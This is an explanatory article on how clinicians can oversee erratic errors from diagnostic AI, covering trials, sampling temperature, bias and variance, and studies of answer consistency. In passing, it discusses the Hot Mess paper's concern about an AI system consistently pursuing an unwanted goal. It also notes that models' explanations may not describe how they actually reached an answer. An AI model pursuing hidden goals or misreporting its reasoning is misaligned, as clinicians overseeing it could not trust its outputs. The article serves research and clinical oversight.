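# Overseeing erratic errors in AI-assisted clinical diagnosis

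## How AI assists diagnosis and who checks it

Diagnosis means finding out which disease explains a patient's symptoms. Clinicians usually start with a list of conditions that could account for the symptoms, called the differential diagnosis, then shorten and reorder it as they question the patient and test results come in. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects physicians' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) cites an estimated diagnostic error rate of about 5% in outpatient care, or some 12 million American adults a year.

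AI tools now contribute at several points in diagnosis, and in most settings a clinician checks their output before it affects the patient. Checking is easier when a tool's mistakes recur on a recognisable kind of case, because the clinician can learn which cases to examine closely. Other mistakes are erratic, and she can't predict them from the kind of case.

### Three forms of assistance

The best-tested tools read images. A typical one is a classifier, a neural network that scores how suspicious a scan looks and flags the scan, or a region of it, when the score passes a set threshold. MASAI, the largest trial that Sánchez reviews, randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme to either standard double reading of their mammograms or reading with AI support. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading,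 and their reading workload fell by 44%. In colonoscopy, similar software marks possible growths during the examination, and a human decides what they are, as in breast screening.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can propose a whole differential diagnosis from text. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this with 100 real patients at a Boston primary care practice. Up to five days before an urgent-care appointment, each patient had a text chat with AMIE, a system that Google built on its Gemini 2.5 models. AMIE asked about the main complaint, chose further questions based on the possible diagnoses so far, gave the patient a summary to correct, and then listed possible diagnoses. The patient's clinician received the list and the transcript before the visit. Eight weeks later, the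 researchers looked up the final diagnosis in each patient's chart. It was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among the top three entries in 75%.

The study's conditions were fairly easy, since it excluded emergencies, known pregnancies, mental health complaints and anyone with more than one main complaint. Results elsewhere are mixed. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) describes a study in *Science* in which an OpenAI model worked from the written records of real emergency patients at three points between triage and admission. Overall, it outperformed two experienced physicians. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which Rao and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 written cases, presented in stages. Every model failed on more than 80% of the differential-diagnosis questions but fewer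 than 40% of the final-diagnosis questions. Rao's explanation is that the models do well once the data are complete but struggle at the open-ended start of a case. AMIE, by contrast, had interviewed its patients before it listed possible diagnoses.

An agent is a language model with access to software tools that works through a case in many steps, each depending on the results of earlier ones. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, built an agent called MIRA and ran it inside a simulated hospital record system. MIRA has 11 tools with more than 85,000 options between them. In a typical appendicitis case, it takes a history, requests the examination findings, orders blood tests and then imaging, starts medication, requests the operation and recommends admission. Across 574 past emergency cases covering eight diseases, its diagnosis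 matched the one in the hospital's records 88.9% of the time, ranging from 72.4% for pneumonia to 98.6% for appendicitis. On a subset of 311 cases, MIRA scored 87.8%, while four board-certified physicians working under the same conditions scored 78.1%.

A second language model played each patient, answering from the documented history, so no live patients were involved. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes another agent, MAI-DxO, which simulates a panel of five doctors with different roles. At each step the panel debates, then asks a question, orders a test, or, if it is certain enough, commits to a diagnosis.

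### Reading the accuracy figures

A test's accuracy includes both sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom it flags, and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. How much a clinician can rely on a flag also depends on prevalence, the share of people tested who have the disease.

If 100 of 1,000 patients with chest pain are having a heart attack, the prevalence is 10%. A tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 90 of those 100 and misses 10. It also flags 90 of the 900 who are not having a heart attack, so half of the 180 flags the clinician sees are false. In a clinic where only 10 patients in 1,000 are having a heart attack, the same tool flags 9 of them and 99 of the others, so only one flag in twelve is correct.

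MASAI is an example of good performance at low prevalence. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% either way. The figures with AI support describe radiologists and software together, not the software alone. The Epic Sepsis Model, an alert for a life-threatening reaction to infection, performed much worse. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, its sensitivity was 33%, its specificity was 83%, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

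These are all averages over many patients. A clinician cannot tell from a sensitivity of 90% which one patient in ten the tool will miss, or whether it would miss the same patient if she ran it again.

### What checking consists of

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians shifting from making decisions to reviewing AI output. They accept, edit or override what the tool produces, which makes them the "final filter". AHRQ adds that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers.

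How much work checking takes depends on the form of assistance. A radiologist can check a flag on a mammogram by looking at the flagged region. Sánchez hypothesizes that checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently, which seems reasonable. To check an agent's conclusion properly, a reviewer must also ask whether the agent ordered the right tests.

In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, a board-certified physician watched every AMIE chat live over a shared screen, a level of supervision for which few clinics could spare a doctor. The physician was told to step in if the patient asked to stop or if there was any sign of danger to the patient or others, severe distress over the chat, or potential clinical harm. None of the 100 chats met those criteria. The physician then went over the conversation with the patient and corrected any errors, and a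 different clinician saw the patient at the appointment. Some tools work without a reviewer. Sánchez describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that met its regulatory targets in a trial of 900 people without a specialist reading the images at the point of care.

When a clinician makes the decision, the tool's own score is a poor guide to the care the patient gets. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4, 74% for those without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 facilities in Kenya, where clinical officers used the medical record with or without a language model's help. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the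 other. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, and the trial found no sign of harm.

Many clinicians now do this kind of reviewing. OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinical questions, had 703,265 active users among US clinicians in June 2026, up from 355 in January 2024. The count comes from a *JAMA* study summarised in Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* points out that OpenEvidence supplied the data and that three of its employees co-wrote the study.

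Questions about diagnosis made up only 13.9% of physicians' queries on the platform, well behind treatment and management. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), just 17% of US physicians said they used AI to assist diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% includes physicians who are merely aware of AI in their practice. Surveys that ask about AI use more broadly report higher figures. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that more than half of physicians told Doximity, which has a commercial interest in the answer, that they use AI daily. Clinicians who use AI do not necessarily trust it. In an Elsevier survey of doctors and nurses in 118 countries, covered in Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance*,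 49% used an AI tool for work and 37% considered such tools trustworthy.

### Why the same question can get two answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The model then computes the next set of probabilities from the text that includes the new token, so an early pick can affect the rest of the answer. For example, once the answer points to a heart attack, the model is more likely to continue writing about the heart.

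A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power of 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model has read a patient's record and is about to name the leading diagnosis. For simplicity, assume each diagnosis is a single token. At a temperature of 1, the model gives 60% to a heart attack, 30% to an aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery) and 10% to a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs). Other temperatures change these probabilities as follows, with rounding.

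| Temperature | Heart attack | Aortic dissection | Pulmonary embolism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |

As the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so its answer should stop varying. It can still vary slightly because small rounding differences in the computation sometimes change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first. A low temperature also does not make the most probable answer correct. Clinicians who use a finished product often cannot see or change the setting.

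Vendor updates can also change a product's answers. A vendor can replace the underlying model, or rewrite the standing instructions that the model receives with every question, without telling users. The same record may then get a different answer in May than in April, even at a temperature of zero.

Most image classifiers use no random sampling. They put a scan through a fixed series of calculations to produce a score, so the same file gets the same score until somebody changes the software. Sánchez's comparison of human and machine reasoning attributes "numerically invariant output for a fixed input" to algorithmic decision support in general. That description fits a typical classifier but is misleading for a language model that samples its words. Consistent output can also be wrong, since a classifier that misses a tumour will miss it again on every rerun of the same file. A second scan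 of the same patient is a new input and may well get a different score.

AI agents vary more from run to run than the language models they are built on, because random sampling also affects which questions they ask and which tests they order. Two runs on the same patient can therefore end with different evidence as well as different conclusions.

### A patient with chest pain

In a hypothetical case, a 61-year-old man with high blood pressure comes to an emergency department two hours after the sudden start of severe chest pain, which has since spread to his back. His electrocardiogram shows nothing specific, and his first blood test shows a slightly raised marker of heart damage. The physician on duty submits the record to a language model, which ranks heart attack first and aortic dissection fourth among the possible diagnoses. Twenty minutes later, a colleague who is unaware of the first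 query submits the identical record to the same model, and it ranks aortic dissection first.

The order matters because the treatments conflict. Doctors commonly give anti-clotting drugs for a heart attack, and those drugs can make the bleeding from a torn aorta much worse. A dissection calls for an urgent scan and often surgery. Suppose this man has a dissection, so the first list had the wrong disease on top.

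With the probabilities in the middle row of the table, two runs would name different leading diagnoses 54% of the time (1 − 0.6² − 0.3² − 0.1² = 0.54). The physician on duty has seen only the first run's list, and nothing in either list shows that another run could differ. Both lists are fluent, cite the patient's findings and give sensible reasons for their order.

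## What makes an error erratic

Submitting the chest-pain record twice exposed a disagreement that neither physician could have seen alone. But repetition does not expose every mistake, because some tools give the same wrong answer on every run. The clinician still cannot tell which patients those tools will get wrong.

An error in an AI's output is erratic if the clinician could not have foreseen it from the kind of case, and systematic if she could have. This distinction overlaps with the older statistical one between variance and bias but does not match it, since some erratic errors have no variance.

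### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Suppose a tool answers the same yes-or-no question about one patient many times. Count each right answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0, so that a perfect tool would average 1. The bias is the distance between the tool's average and 1. (Bias in this sense has nothing to do with prejudice.) The variance is the average squared distance between the single answers and the tool's own average. Together they make up the whole of the average squared error:

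average squared error = bias² + variance

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, a tool that is right on 80% of runs has an average score of 0.8. Its bias is 0.2, so its squared bias is 0.04. Four answers in five lie 0.2 above the average and one in five lies 0.8 below it, so the variance is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. The squared bias and variance add up to 0.20, the same as the share of wrong answers.

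Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, call variance's share of the total "error-incoherence". They devised it for experiments on how AI models fail over long chains of reasoning. For a set of cases, they add up the variances, add up the errors, and divide:

error-incoherence = sum of variances ÷ sum of errors

The result is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if inconsistency accounts for all of its error. The tool above scores 0.16 ÷ 0.20 = 0.8. The paper's main results use a version of the formula based on logarithms of probabilities. The squared-error version, which uses the Brier score, gave similar results and is easier to follow.

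The Brier version also handles questions with more than two possible answers, by treating each diagnosis as a separate yes-or-no question and adding up the results. For the chest-pain patient, the model answered heart attack in 60% of runs, dissection (the correct diagnosis) in 30% and embolism in 10%, so the squared bias is 0.6² + (1 − 0.3)² + 0.1² = 0.86. The variance is 0.54, the same as the chance that two runs disagree. Error-incoherence is 0.54 ÷ (0.86 + 0.54), or about 0.39. The total error of 1.40 exceeds 1 because a wrong answer counts twice, once for the diagnosis it names and once for the one it leaves out. Most of the model's error comes from its steady lean towards a heart attack, even though its runs often disagree.

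### A ratio with a misleading name

Error-incoherence is the share of a tool's error that comes from variance, not how often the tool is wrong. If a tool has the same chance p of being wrong on every case, its variance is p(1 − p) and its total error is p, so its error-incoherence is 1 − p. Such a tool scores 0.5 if it is wrong half the time and 0.999 if it is wrong once in 1,000 answers. Anyone who mistook the score for a failure rate would choose the less accurate of the two. A tool that is never wrong has no score, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

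The paper originally called the measure "incoherence". In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objected sharply to the name, arguing that the paper switched between the word's technical and ordinary meanings. In his example, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would rarely be wrong, yet it would score as almost totally incoherent. A broken model that gave the same answer to every question would score as extremely coherent.

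One of the paper's authors replied in the same thread that the word had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The author added that readers might also take "coherence" to mean how few errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single answer resemble one another. The paper had measured neither. Its revised version uses "error-incoherence" throughout.

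Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, accepted the point about the broken model but defended the measure. He thought it much better for a model to have tiny bias and larger variance, because its bad behaviour would then be less likely to be consistent across copies or over time. That makes sense if the worry is an AI system that steadily pursues an unwanted goal. But a clinician who checks diagnoses wants few errors in total and wants to anticipate the ones that remain, which is often easier when they are consistent.

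### Three tools that are wrong equally often

Three hypothetical tools show how much error-incoherence can differ from what she needs to know. Each has processed the same 100 cases many times and is wrong 20% of the time.

Tool A is wrong on the same 20 of 100 cases on every run, and those cases share a visible feature, such as the patient having a pacemaker. Tool B has a 20% chance of being wrong on any case, on any run. Tool C is wrong on the same 20 cases on every run, but nothing visible sets them apart from the other 80.

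| | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence | Chance of error on the next patient, as far as the clinician can tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 100% with a pacemaker, 0% without |
| Tool B | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 20% for everyone |
| Tool C | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 20% for everyone |

The squared bias for Tools A and C is an average over the 100 cases, with a value of 1 on each of the 20 that they always get wrong and 0 on the rest. Tool B's most common answer is right on every case, but one answer in five is wrong, so its average on each case falls 0.2 short of 1, which gives a squared bias of 0.04.

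Tools A and C have identical statistics, but to the clinician, Tool C looks just like Tool B. With Tool A, she can check the pacemaker patients closely and rely on the output for everyone else. With Tool B or C, she has no reason to check one patient more closely than another. Variance measures how much a tool's answers differ when somebody repeats the question. Tool C's answers never differ, but that doesn't help her tell which ones to doubt.

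A tool can also have high variance and be easy to supervise. Suppose a tool is always right about patients without pacemakers and wrong on half of its runs for the 40 patients who have them. Its overall error rate is again 20%, and its error-incoherence is 0.5. Its errors are still systematic, because the clinician knows which 40 patients to check.

### Three forms of erratic error

Erratic errors take three forms, which differ in what has to change before the error goes away.

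Tool B makes run-to-run errors, which appear on some runs and not on others with the same input. If its first answer is wrong, a second run will give a different answer 80% of the time. Repeating the question therefore reveals many of these errors, though the disagreement alone does not show which answer is right.

A wording-dependent error appears or disappears when someone phrases or orders the same clinical facts differently. Suppose a language model at temperature zero ranks aortic dissection first when the note opens with the patient's back pain, but fourth when the note ends with it. Resubmitting either note unchanged produces the same ranking, so the problem stays hidden until someone rewrites the note. If the model always went wrong when back pain came last, and the clinician knew this, the error would be systematic.

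Whether wording-dependent errors count towards variance depends on what the tester changes between runs. Hägele and colleagues asked a model each multiple-choice question 30 times, three times after each of ten different sets of example questions. Their variance therefore combines the effects of the surrounding text and random sampling. A hospital that resubmits identical records measures only repeatability, which is how consistently the tool answers the same input under the same conditions.

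Tool C makes scattered errors, which recur every time it is run on the same case, although nothing visible sets that case apart. Image classifiers are an obvious source of these errors because most use no random sampling. If one misses a tumour on a mammogram that looks like hundreds it has flagged correctly, a majority vote over many runs will not correct the error.

### Noise in human judgment

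The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein studied the same problem in people. They call unwanted variability in judgments noise, and their equation is the one above, with noise squared in place of variance. Nesterak's interview *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* quotes Kahneman as saying that bias and noise are "equivalent" in the mathematics of accuracy, because they add to the total error in the same way. But they differ for someone trying to predict the next mistake. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate bias with a team at a shooting arcade whose shots all land off target in the same area. An observer can predict where the next shot will land and will start to wonder about the cause.

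The book *Noise* divides the variability in professionals' judgments into several kinds. Level noise is a difference in average judgments, as when one doctor refers 40% of her chest-pain patients to a cardiologist and another refers 20%. If two doctors both refer 30% but choose different patients, the difference is pattern noise. It is stable pattern noise if each doctor would make the same choices next month. Occasion noise comes from passing circumstances. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

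Run-to-run error is the AI counterpart of occasion noise, but it is caused by a random draw rather than something like a bad night's sleep. Wording-dependent error fits the same category less well. The way a doctor phrased a note is a passing circumstance, but the tool's response to that phrasing can be the same every time. Level noise has no erratic counterpart. If one sepsis alert has a lower threshold than another and goes off more often, staff who have used both will soon know it.

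Scattered error corresponds to stable pattern noise, which helps to explain why Tool C has no variance. If many tools like Tool C were each wrong on their own independent set of 20 cases, about 20% of the tools would be wrong on any given case. Averaging over these tools, rather than over repeated runs of one tool, gives a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16, the same as for Tool B. The errors that count as bias in a single tool therefore count as noise when many tools are compared. A hospital with only one tool cannot detect this noise because it has no other tools for comparison.

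### Noise among physicians

Physicians' decisions are noisy too, although medical researchers seldom use the word. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, searched PubMed for studies of random variability in doctors' decisions. Of 2,082 results, 11 qualified, and the reviewers found three more in reference lists. None of the 14 studies discussed noise as a concept, so two of the reviewers matched each study to Kahneman's definitions. They found level noise in eight studies and pattern noise in seven. Of those seven, five showed stable pattern noise and three showed occasion noise; one showed both. They also classified four studies as showing system noise, which is level and pattern noise combined.

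A 1982 survey of surgeons is the most useful study for comparison with AI because it tested whether the same surgeon would give the same opinion again. On 12 of its 19 test cases, at least 20% of the responses changed. If a case had one right answer, a surgeon who reversed was wrong at least once, though the survey does not show which opinion was wrong. The surgeons also disagreed with each other. More than 90% agreed on only 5 of the 19 test cases, whereas more than 95% agreed on 8 of the 9 control cases. Treatment for enlarged prostates shows a level difference between European countries. In one study, plant-based remedies made up 0 to 40% of prescriptions, depending on the country.

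Some of the review's classifications are doubtful. One finding was that paediatric intensive care units with trainee doctors had higher death rates after adjustment for severity. Dlugos and colleagues classify this as system noise, but a difference between recognisable groups of doctors is closer to bias. Another finding was that physicians' survival estimates may be unrelated to patients' outcomes. They classify this as stable pattern noise, but it shows inaccuracy, not necessarily variation. Half of the studies were surveys or questionnaires, and the reviewers excluded decisions made with machine-learning tools. The review is good evidence that noise occurs in many specialties, though under other names. It does not estimate how much noise there is or how a physician's noise compares with a diagnostic tool's.

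### When someone finds the cause

Some errors look random until someone finds out why they happen. Dlugos and colleagues retell an example in which two men who get chest pain at work go to a cardiology clinic. The doctor tells one that he has strained a muscle and refers the other, a farmer, for an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. The difference looks arbitrary to the men when they compare notes, but the doctor refers every farmer with chest pain because he once missed an important diagnosis in a farmer, and anyone who knows this can predict that he will refer the next one.

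The same could happen with Tool C if an engineer discovered that all 20 of its failures came from one scanner that compresses its images. Its errors would change from erratic to systematic without any change to the tool, at least for clinicians who know about the scanner and can see which machine took an image. Whether an error is erratic therefore depends on the user as well as the tool, and two hospitals could classify the same error differently. This makes tools harder to compare, but it seems right for oversight, because clinicians can only act on patterns they know about.

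An engineer may find that the cause of the errors lies in the tool's internal calculations and corresponds to nothing a clinician can see. The errors then remain erratic for the clinician, although the engineer may be able to fix them. Scattered errors may also go uninvestigated for a long time, because they lack the visible consistency that made the observer at the shooting arcade look for a cause.

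People who do investigate can find patterns that are not there. If staff compare Tool C's 20 failures with its 80 successes on 30 characteristics that have nothing to do with the failures, they should expect one or two to look related to them by chance at the usual 5% significance level. A proposed pattern should predict the tool's errors on new cases before anyone relies on it.

### When experts disagree

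An output can be wrong only if there is a right answer, and experts do not agree on one for some questions. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether AI responses to health questions met set criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variance in the judgments, which suggests little level noise, and the criterion explained another 15.8%. They attribute the remaining 81.8% to pattern and occasion noise, but that figure must be too high because it also includes real differences in quality between the responses.

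The best model, which used visible features such as the length of the response, could barely predict which cases would divide physicians. Given one case that divided them and one that did not, it would pick out the divided case 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Experts sometimes disagree about questions that have a right answer. Physicians may argue over whether a man with chest pain has an aortic dissection, but a scan can usually settle it. There may be no such test for whether a patient with mild symptoms should see a specialist. Missing information also causes some disagreement. In a subset of the HealthBench data, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high for questions that lacked context or were ambiguously phrased as for questions with no marked uncertainty. Genuine medical ambiguity made no difference to the odds. But missing information explained only about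 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Bias and error-incoherence are defined only when there is a right answer. Suppose a tool recommends referral on 60% of runs and waiting on 40%. If referral is right, its error is 0.40, its squared bias is 0.16 and its error-incoherence is 0.6. If waiting is right, its error is 0.60, its squared bias is 0.36 and its error-incoherence is 0.4. The variance is 0.24 in both cases because it depends only on the tool's answers. Hägele and colleagues had this problem with open-ended questions about AI safety, and reported only variance for those questions.

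A recorded answer can also be wrong. Hägele and colleagues use formulas that assume every label is correct, but the AMIE and MIRA studies used the diagnosis in the patient's chart or hospital record as the label. If a record is wrong and the tool gives the correct diagnosis on every run, the formulas will count the tool's correct answers as pure bias. Testers can measure repeatability without knowing the right diagnosis, so it avoids this problem.

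## How often diagnostic AI contradicts itself

Researchers have tested how consistently models answer medical questions, but much of the evidence comes from treatment decisions, exam questions and risk scores rather than diagnoses. The results range from perfect agreement to agreement no better than a coin toss.

### Identical questions, different answers

Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, gave six models four short hospital cases that each required a yes or no answer, and repeated each case five times per model. In one, a man with heart failure had haemoglobin that had fallen just below the usual threshold for a transfusion. In another, a woman wanted to go home two days after doctors had sealed a bleeding ulcer, and the question was whether to restart her anti-clotting drug first. The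 researchers used the models' public websites at their default settings and entered the same words in a new session each time.

A model's score on each case was the share of its five answers that matched its most common one. Six models and four cases give 24 sets of five answers. All five agreed in 12 sets, one differed in six sets, and the other six split three to two. The paper describes the score as running from 0 to 1 and reports a low of 0.6, which is the lowest score possible with five yes-or-no answers. Answering by coin toss would score 0.69 on average. Across the 24 sets, two answers picked at random from the same set would contradict each other 25% of the time.

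Grok 3's answers split three to two on three of the four cases, while OpenEvidence never changed its answer. In a post for Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the researchers wrote that they were not entirely surprised that the models disagreed with each other, since six clinicians probably would too. They were more surprised that the same model gave different answers to the same case.

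These results don't measure how often the models make errors from run to run. Landon and colleagues chose decisions on which guidelines give little direction and doctors differ, so a reversal does not show that either answer was wrong. A model can also get a perfect consistency score with faulty reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.0 on the case of a man with a small rise in a kidney marker because it advised against discharge all five times, but it consistently misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury.

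Consistency varies even more widely in cancer care. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies of models doing the work of a tumour board, a meeting at which specialists agree on a patient's treatment. Only nine of those studies repeated identical queries. In a study of 362 breast cancer patients, 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were 100% consistent in a study of head and neck cancer.

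Konzmann and colleagues suggest that stability varies with the model's architecture. That may be true, but the two studies also covered different cancers, and the share of "fully consistent" responses depends on how many times the tester repeats the question. A tool that gives its usual answer on 90% of runs has a 73% chance of giving it on all of three runs, but only a 35% chance of giving it on all of ten. The same tool could therefore look fairly steady in one study and erratic in another. Settings also affect stability, and only three of the 31 studies fully reported theirs.

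*A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* comes closer to diagnosis. It uses US medical licensing questions and real cases from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, which takes patients whose doctors have been unable to identify their illness. The framework separates repeatability, which is consistency under the same conditions, from reproducibility, which is consistency when the conditions change. For each, it measures how similar the answers are in meaning and how stable the token generation is. Two answers that name the same disease in different words therefore count as consistent in meaning.

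Neither repeatability nor reproducibility correlated with diagnostic accuracy. The models' responses also varied less on the rare-disease cases, which other doctors had already failed to diagnose, than on the exam questions. The paper suggests that a complex real case narrows what the model can plausibly write. A clinician who expects a tool's answers to vary more when a case is hard could be badly misled.

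### The same facts in different words

Measuring the effect of wording requires rewrites that don't change the facts. This is hard to ensure because software that scores sentence similarity may rate "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" as close, even though they are opposites.

In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) checked more carefully than most that rewording a question hadn't changed its meaning. They had a language model rewrite 200 multiple-choice medical questions in ten ways each, such as spelling out abbreviations, reordering the sentence or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. Three other models then judged whether the original and the rewrite implied each other. If at least two of the three judged that they did, the rewrite went on to two further models and a clinician. Of the 2,000 rewrites,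 1,761 passed.

The researchers gave the originals and the rewrites to 16 freely downloadable models. They took the most probable of the five answer options as each model's answer instead of letting it sample words, so any change in the answer came from the wording.

The answer changed on 7% to 17% of rewrites, depending on the model and the question set. On 15% to 37% of questions, at least one rewrite turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. The second range is higher mainly because each question had about nine rewrites, and one such change was enough for the question to count. The risk for a clinician who submits a note once is closer to the first range, although that range also includes switches from one wrong answer to another.

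The most disruptive kinds of rewriting included reframing the question and replacing clinical terms with the lay language patients use to describe their symptoms. Abbreviations and the switch from active to passive voice mattered less. A clinician who knew that lay wording makes a model less stable still would not know which answers it had changed. The model's confidence was little help, since it often stayed much the same when the answer changed.

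On questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam, the most accurate model was also the most sensitive to wording. It got 72% of questions right, but for 37% of them, whether it was right depended on the wording. A much smaller model got only 29% right, but its correctness depended on the wording for just 15% of questions. Poor knowledge can look like stability because a model that gets a question wrong however it is phrased never switches between right and wrong answers.

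The study probably overstates the problem for hospitals, for two reasons. Its models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the models behind major commercial products. The researchers also ran them in compressed form. When they reran eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at full precision, the share of questions with a flip fell in 13 of 16 comparisons. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 20% to 12% on one question set.

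In *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models*, D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues (2026) gave six small medical models the same 91 questions on hormone disorders in children, using two prompts with slightly different instructions and the temperature set to zero. For three of the better models, the answers under the two prompts matched on only 52% to 70% of questions, yet accuracy changed by at most two percentage points.

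Accuracy can stay level while the answers change because some go from right to wrong, others from wrong to right, and many from one wrong option to another. These three models were right only 30% to 35% of the time, with five options to choose from. A model that is close to guessing can easily switch answers, so a stronger model might well be more consistent. D'Amario and colleagues also found that running the same prompt on a different graphics card and software version changed some models' answers, even at a temperature of zero. They had planned to have GPT-4o grade the responses but gave up because its grading was inconsistent.

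Another kind of test adds facts that should not matter. In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) invented 50 psychiatric patients, each with 15 relevant characteristics, and asked four models to score each patient's risk of needing hospital care. They then added, five at a time, up to 50 details such as eye colour, favourite season and whether the patient liked chocolate. They used four styles of prompt and ran every combination five times, for a total of 44,000 runs.

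According to the abstract, the added details significantly increased both the risk scores and their variability across all models and prompts, but the paper's table of results is more mixed. The shift in the score grew significantly with the number of details in ten of the 16 combinations of model and prompt. Only eight pass the stricter threshold that the researchers set to allow for multiple tests. GPT-4o mini showed the effect under every prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 under two and Gemini 2.5 Flash under one.

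The largest jump came with the first five details, which Panda and colleagues take as a sign that even a little irrelevant information destabilises a model. But ordinary variation between runs could explain at least part of the jump. They measured the shift as the absolute difference between the average of five runs with the details and the average of five runs without them. Before they add any details, that difference is zero by definition. Afterwards, run-to-run variation is enough to make it positive, even if eye colour has no effect on the model's output. A second set of five runs without the details would have shown how much of the jump was noise.

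The list of "insignificant" details is also debatable, since it includes exercise and relationship status, which a psychiatrist might reasonably ask about. Other details are harder to defend as relevant. One model's explanation of its score added 0.5 to a patient's risk for having a driving licence, described as a "potential barrier to accessing care". As Panda and colleagues acknowledge, models do not always describe accurately how they reached an answer, so the licence may not have affected the score.

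### Wrong in the same way every time

Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, asked five small models 600 medical questions, each phrased five ways, at a temperature of zero. Gemma 2, the smallest, gave the most consistent answers of the five but was the least accurate of the four models trained to follow instructions. On 77 of the 200 MedQA questions, it chose the same wrong option under all five phrasings, a pattern Hariprasad calls "reliable incorrectness".

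Gemma 2 gave the same answer under all five phrasings on 127 of those 200 questions. If 77 of these answers were wrong, 50 (39%) were right. Its accuracy over all 200 questions was 40%, so its matching answers were no more likely to be correct than its answers overall. A physician who rephrased her question four times and got the same answer each time would have had no more reason to trust it.

Hariprasad did not examine what the questions behind these 77 errors have in common, so the errors could be scattered or systematic. One of the other question sets came with subject labels, but the sample was not balanced by specialty, and the paper gives no breakdown.

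One failure in the study did follow a pattern. Telling a model to answer as a practising physician usually made it less accurate. Phi-3 Mini got 48% of MedQA questions right when asked directly and 26.5% when told to answer as a physician. Although the effect depends on wording, these errors are systematic because anyone who knows about the effect can avoid it.

The tumour-board studies also contain errors that a clinician could learn to expect. Konzmann and colleagues found that models agreed with the specialists in up to 94% of cases for common cancers with clear guidelines, such as breast and prostate cancer, but did much worse on rare ones such as sarcoma. In one study of brain tumours, ChatGPT-4 matched the experts on clear-cut cases and leaned towards treatment in borderline ones. A clinician who knows this can be sceptical when the tool recommends treating a frail patient whose case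 is borderline. Konzmann and colleagues caution that the link between complexity and agreement comes from comparing very different studies. Even within breast cancer, agreement ranged from 16% to 94%, depending largely on the model, the prompt and the quality of the study.

Clinicians would like a warning sign for each case. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested one possible sign, whether a model gives consistent answers about the medical concept involved. In their tests, a model produces something and later judges its own work. For example, it rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the rewritten question. Some models failed to pick the option they had just made correct.

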